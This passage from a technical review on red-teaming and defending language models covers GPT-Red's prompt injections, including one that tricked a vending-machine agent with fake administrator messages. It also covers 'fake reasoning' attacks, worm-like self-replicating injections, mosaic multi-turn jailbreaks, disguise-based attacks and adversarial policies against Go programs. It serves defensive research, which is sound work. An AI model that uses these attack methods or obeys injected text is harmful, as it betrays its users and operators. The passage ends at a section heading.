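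Some useless attacks still got through. In one task the defender had to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules like this one.

Each training round has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, a set of files and a defender model.
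2. It picks the place where the attacker may insert text, and gives the attacker a goal and the information the threat model allows.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
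6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

An attacker uses its queries more effectively by revising earlier attempts than by starting over each time. In a test, an attacker with no red-teaming training succeeded more often with successive revisions than with the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

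### A population of defenders

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against new ones.

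The approach resembles policy-space response oracles, which also train each new player against a collection of opponents. But none of the seven steps solves a game to decide how often each defender should appear, so the training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Training could also have gone in circles, as it did for the company that kept switching filters. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from every stage. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, including the early ones, which suggests that the attacker was gaining skills without forgetting old ones.

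To compare its attacker with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Training explains only part of this gap, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit a single attack and considerably better when it could query the defender first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

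GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false information that made its message seem to come from an administrator.

### How much GPT-5.6 improved

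OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The results vary widely with the test:

| Attacks | Share GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, tasks and a whole field of use kept out of training | just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red's "fake reasoning" attacks | 95.9% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | more than 96% |
| Attacks written by people for the contest | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
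| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 99.95% |

"Fake reasoning" attacks imitate the model's private reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of them. The contest used indirect prompt injections, which attackers plant in material an agent reads. In direct injections, the attacker writes the user's message and tries to override the developer's instructions.

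The first row is the most informative about unfamiliar attacks and the least reassuring. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on new tasks and on agentic coding, which they had left out of this training. Between 11% and nearly half of the attacks succeeded on these tests. The defence was therefore far from complete, even allowing for the severity of a test that selects the strongest attacks and for grading errors that prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of the sets.

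The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because those attacks were fixed and written by people who had never seen GPT-5.6. A persistent attacker could also succeed with direct injections, despite their low success rate. At 0.05% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The order of moves also favoured GPT-5.6. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red had no chance to train against GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red could still revise its drafts after querying GPT-5.6, but its weights stayed the same. An attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do better.

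OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that its safety gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The company also trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-message conversations, so the results are weaker evidence about those attacks.

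GPT-Red has since found a threat that a game with a single planted text does not fully capture. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that some injections made agents copy the attack into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw this only in simulations. If another agent reads one of those copies, the attack reaches that agent without the attacker planting anything new, and the success rate for a single run does not measure the further damage. OpenAI plans to train future models against self-reproduction, and outside commentators also advise companies to limit which agents can write files or send messages.

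## Attacks spread over many messages and defences that mislead the attacker

Self-RedTeam and most of the other training games give the defender a single prompt to judge. An attacker who can send several messages can split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. Whether this works depends on how much of the conversation the defender can see. Attackers also need to know which attempts succeeded to find a prompt that works, so a defender can mislead them with false signs of success.

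### Harmless requests that add up

*Reflections and Fragments* uses the term "mosaic attack" for an attack whose harm comes only from combining several messages, and models it as a game. The messages don't have to escalate as they do in Crescendo, an older multi-message jailbreak in which each message goes a little further than the last.

The game lasts a fixed number of turns. In each turn the user sends a message, and the defender answers or refuses. Only the user knows whether the goal is malicious. The game has one test for harm in a single exchange (a message and its answer) and another for harm in the whole conversation. In a mosaic, the conversation is harmful even though each exchange is harmless when tested alone. The defender scores −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise. A separate score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the defender helps harmless users.

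### Why the defender needs a memory

Suppose a harmful document has three parts that are harmless separately. An attacker's first two messages contain parts A and B, and the third asks for part C. A student also asks for part C in a third message, after two messages about something else. If the defender answers, the student gets the help they need, but the attacker gets a complete document. A defender who sees only the current message cannot be both perfectly safe and helpful here:

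1. The third message is the same in both conversations, so the defender answers it with the same probability p.
2. The attacker can send A and B whatever the defender replies, so the attack always reaches the third message. It then succeeds with probability at least p.
3. A defender who never fails must therefore set p to 0.
4. With p at 0, the student always gets a refusal.

Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because a defender who answers half the time helps only half of these students and still completes the document for at least half of the attackers.

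A fixed window of recent messages fails for the same reason. If the defender sees the last 20 messages, the attacker can send A and B, then 19 harmless messages, and then ask for C. The defender can no longer see A or B, and a student could have sent the same last 20 messages. The theorem assumes that the window contains only the user's messages. A defender who could also reread its own replies could put a warning in one reply and repeat it in later ones, which would amount to an unlimited memory.

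A developer could instead limit conversations to the length of the window, but an attacker can open a new conversation or use several accounts. The researchers prove that coordinated attackers are no stronger than a single attacker if the defender sees every message they send. A memory that covers only one account doesn't meet that condition.

### The watchman

The defender doesn't need to keep the whole conversation. A watchman, as the researchers call it, is a running summary that the system updates from the old summary, its last reply and the new message. They prove that a defender with a watchman can avoid every failure and still help harmless users, under four conditions:

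- The summary always distinguishes conversations in which answering now could lead to harm from those in which it could not. "Could lead to harm" means that some later messages would complete the harm even if the defender refused all of them.
- Every answer that a harmless user needs is safe to give by that test.
- Refusing every message never causes harm.
- Harmless users whose summary and current message are the same can all be helped by the same answer.

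The defender refuses when the summary indicates a risk and answers otherwise. This is safe because, in any finished conversation, the summary indicated no risk at the last message the defender answered. Answering that message and refusing all later ones therefore could not end in harm, and that is what the defender did. If the defender answered nothing, the third condition applies.

The second condition is hard to meet because a chemistry teacher and an attacker might send exactly the same messages for a whole conversation. A defender who remembers every message still cannot tell them apart, so a defender who must never let an attack succeed has to refuse both.

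An exact watchman may also need a very large number of states. Suppose the harm requires m parts, in any order. The watchman has to remember which parts have appeared, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^m possible sets. Suppose instead that two sets, A and B, shared a state, and that A contained a part that B lacked. If the attacker then sent every part missing from A, A would be complete and B would not, but the watchman would be in the same state for both.

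With 20 parts there are more than a million possible states, but a checklist of 20 yes-or-no entries can record any of them. The main difficulty for the developer is knowing which parts belong on the list and which combinations are harmful. If the developer can only test combinations one by one, and the results follow no pattern, 30 remembered items could require more than a billion tests. But if adding an item never makes a harmful combination harmless, one test of all the items together shows whether any combination of them is harmful.

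Learning the harmful combination from examples can also take a lot of data. Suppose there are 50 topics, one unknown set of five is harmful, and each labelled example covers at most ten topics. The paper's bound implies that identifying the set with certainty takes at least 8,408 examples. After only 1,000 examples, a monitor guaranteed to catch the harmful set would, on average, refuse at least 76% of all five-topic conversations unnecessarily.

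A monitor can make do with far fewer examples if it only has to be right about typical conversations, but an attacker will look for the untypical ones. For a monitor that decides partly at random, let δ be the highest probability that it misses a risk at any point in any conversation. Over N turns, the chance of failure is at most

N × δ

With δ at 1%, this limit is 3% for a three-turn conversation and 50% for one with 50 turns. The loss of helpfulness from false alarms does not grow with length in this way, so longer conversations justify accepting more false alarms. The limit is no help with a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same conversation, because δ is 100% if such a monitor misses even one risky conversation.

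### Helpfulness subject to zero failures

Because refusing everything is perfectly safe here too, the researchers also take helpfulness into account. Let D₀ be the set of defenders who never fail against any attacker, and let B(u, d) be the average help that defender d gives harmless user u. The developer should then look for

max over d in D₀ (min over u of B(u, d))

If one defender in D₀ scores 0.9 for students and 0.2 for nurses, and another scores 0.5 for both, the second is better under this rule. A defender that refuses everyone scores 0. The watchman defender is optimal under this rule if two further assumptions hold. The first is that helpfulness adds up message by message. The second is that wherever the watchman makes the defender refuse a harmless user, some attacker could reach the same point and turn any answer into harm.

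The rule gives little guidance when the defender cannot tell a harmless user from an attacker. If the teacher can get useful help only from an unsafe answer, every defender in D₀ scores 0 for the teacher, and the rule no longer ranks any of them above one that refuses everything. Language models also usually have some small chance of giving any answer, including a harmful one, so few real systems would belong to D₀. In practice, a developer would have to choose a small failure rate to allow.

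### Tests on three open models

The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three-turn conversations, giving each its own adapter on a frozen model. A judge model scored each turn's progress towards the harmful goal and distinguished attacks that the defender had stopped from attacks that had lost their harmful content. The defender could read the whole conversation, so the experiments do not test memory over long conversations.

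The table shows percentages before and after training the defender, with an untrained attacker. The first column of results uses 100 malicious requests that the researchers had set aside from the collection that supplied the training data.

| Model | Attack success: set-aside requests | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Attack success: Crescendo | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
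| Qwen3.6 35B | 17.0 → 7.7 | 15.4 → 7.3 | 28 → 27 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0 → 48.5 | 42.1 → 36.2 | 73 → 61 | 0.1 → 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5 → 4.6 | 6.0 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 5.8 | not reported |

Training roughly halved the success rate of mosaic attacks on Qwen but reduced it much less on Gemma. Against Crescendo, an attack that was not in the training, only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant. The two models' attack success rates are not comparable, because a copy of each model judged that model's conversations. The paper reports larger improvements on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, but 475 of AdvBench's 520 requests were in the training data.

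Greater caution explains some of the improvement. After training, Qwen refused 42% of first messages in the WildJailbreak attacks, up from 27%, even though a mosaic has barely begun at that point. Gemma still refused only 2–3% of first messages, but its refusals of third messages rose from 7% to 22%. This is closer to how a defender would behave if it detected the attack from the combined messages, but Gemma also began to refuse one in ten harmless requests.

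Training also improved the attackers. On the set-aside requests, their success against the untrained defender rose from 17% to 29% on Qwen and from 63% to 74% on Gemma. In a separate WildJailbreak test on Qwen, the trained defender halved the trained attacker's success, so the defender's advantage did not depend on facing a weak attacker. Some WildJailbreak goals may not suit a mosaic. When the researchers used Qwen3.6 to split 40,000 WildJailbreak requests into parts, a larger Qwen model classified only 39% of the results as keeping the original intent.

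### Disguises and a limited budget

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study an attacker who disguises a harmful goal instead of spreading it over several messages. The disguises, which they call skills, include metaphor, poetry and technical jargon, and the attacker can combine several. Their basic game makes three main assumptions:

- The defender has a limited budget of effort to divide among pairs of a goal and a disguise.
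- Any answer that gets past the defender is worth the same to the attacker.
- Effort spent on one disguise gives no protection against another.

Suppose the attacker has four equally likely goals and ten disguises, which makes 40 pairs. One unit of effort blocks one pair completely, and the defender has four units. The attacker uses the least protected disguise for each goal, so the defender can do no better than spread the effort evenly. Each pair is then blocked 10% of the time, and attacks succeed 90% of the time. In general, with c units of effort, n disguises and a most likely goal of probability p, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

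1 − (c/n) × p

If the attacker combines two disguises, n rises from 10 to 45 and the success rate rises to 97.8%. With three disguises, n is 120 and the success rate is 99.2%. The number of combinations grows much faster than any realistic budget.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Training a model to recognise metaphors probably helps it with allegories. Complicated disguises also make answers less useful, and Wu and colleagues account for this in a second version of the game. If each disguise makes the answer a tenth less useful, one disguise is worth 0.9 × 90% = 81% in the example, and two are worth 0.81 × 97.8% = 79%. The attacker then prefers a single disguise. Wu and colleagues prove that some finite number of disguises is always best and conclude that defenders can concentrate on moderately complicated attacks. But the proof sets no limit on that number, so it could be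 large if usefulness falls slowly.

The results of their experiments went in the predicted direction. They counted an attack as successful if a filter let the answer through and a judge model rated it at least slightly helpful to the attacker. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 20% with two available disguises to 45% with ten, and to 50% when the attacker combined two. On GPT-4.1, the rate was 48% with single disguises. Because answers only had to be slightly helpful, these rates overstate how often an attacker would get what they wanted.

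### False signs of success

Wu and colleagues propose that the defender mislead the attacker by appearing to accept a malicious request while returning something harmless and uninformative. The attacker then believes that a well-defended disguise is a weak point. In the example, the defender sets up one decoy for each goal and spends one unit of effort on each, and an attacker who relies on the decoys always fails. Wu and colleagues prove that a misled attacker never does better than the attacker in the original game, and that the number of combinations no longer matters.

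The proof assumes that the attacker believes the feedback. The table compares three kinds of attacker in the example:

| Defender's use of four units | Believes the feedback | Ignores it and picks a disguise at random | Can check whether an answer is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One decoy for each goal | 0% | 90% | 100% |

An attacker who suspects deception can get back to the original 90% success rate by choosing a disguise at random, because only one in ten is a decoy. An attacker who can check which disguises work does even better, because the defender has left the other nine unprotected. Misleading feedback therefore removes the advantage only of attackers who trust it. If a share v of attackers check and the rest trust the feedback, a share v of attacks succeed, which is less than 90% unless nearly everyone checks. But one attacker who checks can tell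 others which disguises work.

Wu and colleagues estimated how much this defence would reduce successful attacks if it fooled the attacker, but their experiment does not show whether it would. They forced the attacker to use the disguises that each model already resisted best, as if the deception had worked. The success rate fell by 71% on GPT-3.5 and by 40% on GPT-4 (from 52% to about 31%).

Other researchers have built defences that mislead the attacker. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating models, one of which writes vague, long-winded replies to convince attackers that they are close to a jailbreak. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gives automated attackers replies that only look like successful jailbreaks. It reports cutting attack success by up to 94% with no loss in the model's ability to follow instructions. This defence works by fooling the judge model that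 an automated attacker usually relies on to recognise success. Attackers who run the code they receive, or compare an answer with a textbook, are harder to fool.

*AgentSnare* (2026) comes closer to testing such an attacker. It creates decoys in web applications to trap AI agents trying to break in. When an agent knew about the decoys and checked for them, the defence's score for defusing attacks fell from 96.5% to 77.6%, while its scores for delaying and diverting the agent held up. But the decoys ran in an environment the defender controlled, whereas somebody who gets a program from a chatbot can test it on their own computer.

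Another approach is to make possible flaws harder to check. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, which adds decoy flaws to a software project to waste the effort of agents looking for real ones. Each decoy looks like ordinary code but contains a condition that is hard to resolve, and each is built differently, so the agent has to check them separately. An agent that reports a decoy without proof adds a false finding to its results. This works even if the agent knows that some flaws are decoys, as long as it can't easily tell which.

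Decoys may be most useful for detecting attackers. In simulated attacks on computer networks, *Perry* (2025) found that fixed decoys delayed many attackers without stopping them, because the attackers were fast enough to try every path. Deception that reacted to events stopped many more, since defenders could use it to identify and remove attackers. A chatbot provider could similarly use a decoy to decide which accounts to investigate.

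A misleading reply can also deceive a harmless user, whereas a harmless user who gets a refusal knows it and can rephrase the request. With the filter described earlier, about 105 harmless users would receive a fake answer for every attacker misled, because it raised that many false alarms for each attack it caught.

### An equilibrium that holds only nearby

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model a jailbreak as a series of moves in which the defender commits to a reply and the attacker sees it before writing the next message. The defender should therefore consider how the attacker could use each reply. For instance, a reply that declines a request but offers a safer tip can give the attacker something to ask about next.

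In principle, the defender could work backwards from the last turn and choose the best reply at every point. That is intractable, because the number of possible conversations is unlimited. Han and Zhu instead check only the neighbourhood of the current conversation h. Let v(h) be 1 if the conversation has produced a jailbreak and 0 if not, and let v̄(h) be the average success rate of nearby variations. They call the situation a local ε-equilibrium if v(h) = 0 and

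v̄(h) ≤ v(h) + ε

The larger ε has to be for this to hold, the more prompts similar to the one the defender blocked would still work.

Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker's next prompts and stores those that would succeed, along with any that already have. It then blocks new prompts that are very similar in meaning to a stored one (cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more). On DeepSeek-V3, this cut the average number of successful jailbreaks over 200 rounds from 79.0 to 39.4 against their stronger attacker, which is still about one round in five. Over 100 rounds, the number fell from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus and from 36.0 to 23.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama 3.1 70B. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the defence is precise, but they report no test on harmless requests.

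The local condition is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium, which requires that even the attacker's best alternative fail. If one of 100 nearby variations works, v̄ is 1% and the condition holds with ε at 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works. The condition also doesn't cover distant prompts, such as a translation into another language or a fresh start on a different subject. And because the Purple Agent's blocking rule compares single prompts, it must treat the student's request for part C the same as the attacker's, so only the model behind it could tell them apart.

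## Testing the defence with attackers it has not met

A defence that holds against the attacker it trained with may still fail against a new one. Standard test sets no longer reveal much about the best models. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026. The developer therefore needs attackers who target this particular defence.

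### Why a test gives only a lower bound

No test attacker can do better than a best response, so if a test attacker succeeds 5% of the time, the worst-case success rate is at least 5%, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the value of the game from the test attacker's success rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. Nobody knows that value for a large language model, so testers usually report the success rate itself. A high rate shows that the defence is weak, but a low rate may only reflect a weak test attacker.

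Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much a test attacker can miss. They trained an attacker against a fixed poker player and compared it with an older attacker that relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb. They used very simple players whose true exploitability they could calculate:

| Player under test | Share of exploitability found by the trained attacker | Share found by the rule-based attacker |
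|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

Each of the two attackers missed about a third of the weakness in a different case, and a tester with only that attacker would not have known. Running both and keeping the higher result found 99% of the weakness in each case.

Ordinary matches can miss even more of a player's weaknesses. In Leduc, a small version of poker, a near-optimal player won an average of 0.72 per game from a weak learned player, while a best response would have won about 2.4. The near-optimal player's strategy is safe against everyone but isn't tuned to exploit this opponent's particular mistakes.

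Timbers and colleagues also suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs. A chess program that loses only to one clever line of play is much harder to beat than one that always resigns, but the two are equally exploitable because a best response beats both every time.

### A procedure for adaptive tests

An adaptive test lets the attacker adjust to the finished defence. It has five steps:

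1. Freeze the defence, including the model, its instructions and its filters. The attacker then faces a fixed opponent, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a best response.
2. Show the defence to the attacker. Explain how it works and allow queries, because real attackers may find out.
3. Search or train afresh against this version. Use several kinds of attacker, including people, and start them from different points.
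4. Raise the attacker's budget until the success rate levels off, and report the rate at each budget.
5. Measure over-refusal and ordinary performance on the same frozen version.

Any repair creates a new defence, so the developer has to repeat the test.

### Opponents that win without playing well

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that attackers can beat agents trained through self-play to control simulated robots. They can do so even though games should favour the defender, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and self-play gives an agent a great deal of practice against an opponent trying to beat it.

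In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training. The new blocker won 86% of games. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner responded with bad moves.

Two further tests explain why this worked. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, though it did worse against the normal one. The new blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone wasn't the cause. A tester who had tried only odd or random behaviour would have concluded that the runner was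 robust.

Training the runner against the new blocker protected it from that blocker. The researchers then repeated the attack and found another blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically obstructing it.

### Superhuman Go programs

Those robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger agent might have resisted the attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. After they patched this weakness, that attacker lost all 1,000 games, but a new attacker trained against the patched program won all 1,048 of its games.

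The new attacker also won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attacker itself loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, so the estimate gives no early warning. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

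In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later repairs and two defences of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and repairing the program, for nine rounds. The other replaced the program's network with a vision transformer, a different design. Newly trained or retrained attackers beat them all:

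| Program | Attacker's win rate | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% | 512 |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

In each of the nine rounds, the repaired program quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time, but it did not recognise variations on the ring that a human player would handle easily. The attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program.

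The attacks succeeded less often when the program looked ahead at more positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% when the program examined 4,096 positions to 27% when it examined 65,536. *Beyond the Board* does not present the extra look-ahead as a complete defence. Even 27% is a high failure rate for a program that no human can beat in normal play.

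The nine-round program also shows why a tester shouldn't trust a single plateau. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions levelled off at 4% when the program examined 4,096. Another attacker, which had trained for longer, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions, so the first had stopped improving well short of the worst case. A tester with only the first attacker might have wrongly concluded that looking further ahead had solved the problem.

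### Training against a population

Self-play with a single opponent may leave whole kinds of play unexplored. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained an agent against a population of opponents, then froze it and trained new attackers against it. In Laser Tag, a simple game on a grid, an attacker needed on average fewer than 15 million time steps to outperform an agent that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Training against a population of 80 opponents nearly doubled the time an attacker needed.

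With this remedy, training the agent and its 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps in total as training the agent alone. Attackers that kept training still came to outperform the population-trained agents on average. In a second game, two opponents helped as much as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on its size. The extra training may be worthwhile for a developer who can limit how often attackers query the model, since doubling the number of queries an attack needs could push it past that limit.

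A more recent test found less benefit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents for the fighting game Street Fighter, some of them trained in a league, where they faced a changing collection of opponents. A newly trained attacker beat the league agents 94% of the time from either side of the screen. It beat agents trained without a league 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other.

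### Twelve published defences for language models

Language models allow far more moves than Go. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

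| Defence | Attack success in fixed tests | Attack success in adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which use prompts to keep the model on its task | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other three filters, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it. The rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

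Two of the results bear directly on game-theoretic defences. Data Sentinel was trained with a minimax objective and was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the new attacker bypassed it in every case. A minimax objective protects only against attackers no stronger than the one used in training, as with the image classifiers that failed under a stronger attack. The other result concerns MELON, which relies partly on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when it did, so secrecy helped only a little.

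Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not look for the cheapest successful attack. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unskilled attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model reliably. Of four leading models tested in July, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

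Models trained in attacker-defender games also do worse against attacks made for them. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame had cut the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made attacks on Qwen2.5 7B to 16.8% and 4.7%. Paulus and colleagues then ran four automated attackers directly against the finished models:

| Attacker | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 23.4% | 25.3% |
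| AdvGame's own attacker | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame is clearly better against three of the attackers and slightly worse against GCG. An attacker free to choose would use the most successful method, so the figures to compare are 40.9% and 25.3%. Both are lower bounds because a fifth attacker could raise either.

Over-refusal matters here too. Nasr and colleagues found that the filters already raised more false alarms than other defences, and that catching the remaining attacks would mean raising many more. Zorz describes a better result for PIPETTE, a method that trains agents on more varied prompt injections. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. Without an attack, one hardened agent finished 65% of its tasks, up from 62%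 before the training, so its added safety did not come from abandoning tasks.

### What people find that programs miss

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants alongside their automated tests. The participants collectively broke every scenario in a subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them. This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker. Programs have also improved, and GPT-Red has since beaten human red-teamers in a different set of scenarios. But the crowd found working attacks in scenarios where the program found none, and a developer who had relied on the program would have missed them.

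Much public red-teaming takes place on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of its contests, in which people attacked agents for prize money. One participant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records over several messages. The contest also included attacks through images. An automated test that sends a single text message cannot find either kind of weakness.

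The contests continue on a larger scale. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections this autumn, with new scenarios each week. In the first contest, in 2024, attackers usually broke even the best-guarded models within about a day, and developers have made them considerably more robust since. The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people are able and willing to do it. A low success rate in a recent contest may therefore partly reflect a shortage of strong attackers.

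### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is s, the probability of this result is (1 − s)^300. The largest s that still gives it a 5% chance is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n.

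The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first attacker, which put that attacker's success rate below 0.3%. This conclusion was sound for the first attacker, but the next one won every game. Another million games against the first attacker would not have revealed that the patched KataGo was vulnerable to a different one.

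The attempts also have to be independent. Zorz reports on a tool that collected 7,132 successful prompt injections. The researchers suspect that many of these were rewordings of a few tricks. Suppose a tester's 300 attempts are ten tricks, each worded 30 ways, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together. The test then has only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%.

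Adaptive attackers deliberately build each attempt on the last, so their attempts are not independent trials. The tester should therefore treat a whole campaign by such an attacker as a single trial.

### The rate per attempt and the rate per attacker

Data from a single public contest can give very different attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They held 271,588 conversations with the models and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 counted as successful attacks. The success rate is therefore 3.2% if every conversation counts as an attempt, but 12.8% if only submissions do. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so reworded copies of an attack still count separately.

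Neither figure measures the chance that a determined attacker gets through. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer, with totals for 26 models. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once, averaging 133 successes each. If everyone had made the average of about 1,260 attempts, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded. The actual share was much lower, probably because some people gave up early and some were much better at it than others.

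In Gray Swan's contest of 16–27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries against the first model for a 95% chance of success, and about 25 against the second. This difference matters much more if the provider closes accounts after 50 suspicious messages than if attackers can try as often as they like.

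The test of 300 attempts without a success gives less assurance against an attacker who can try many times. The true success rate could still be just under 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester would need about 58,400 attempts without a success.

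The alternative is to recruit 59 attackers, give each 1,000 attempts and see all of them fail. This takes about the same number of attempts and supports the same claim, but it also lets the attackers learn from their failures. The claim then applies only to attackers like those 59. If they were students working for a small prize, their failures are weak evidence that a well-funded criminal group would also fail.

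## Proving bounds that hold for every attacker in a class

Cryptographers once relied on failed attacks as evidence of security, much as testers of AI systems do now. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how people considered early ciphers secure until somebody broke them, because they had no rigorous way to measure security. Cryptographers now define security as a game and prove a limit on how often any attacker in a stated class can win. Researchers have proved such limits for a few narrow properties of AI systems.

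### The security game of cryptography

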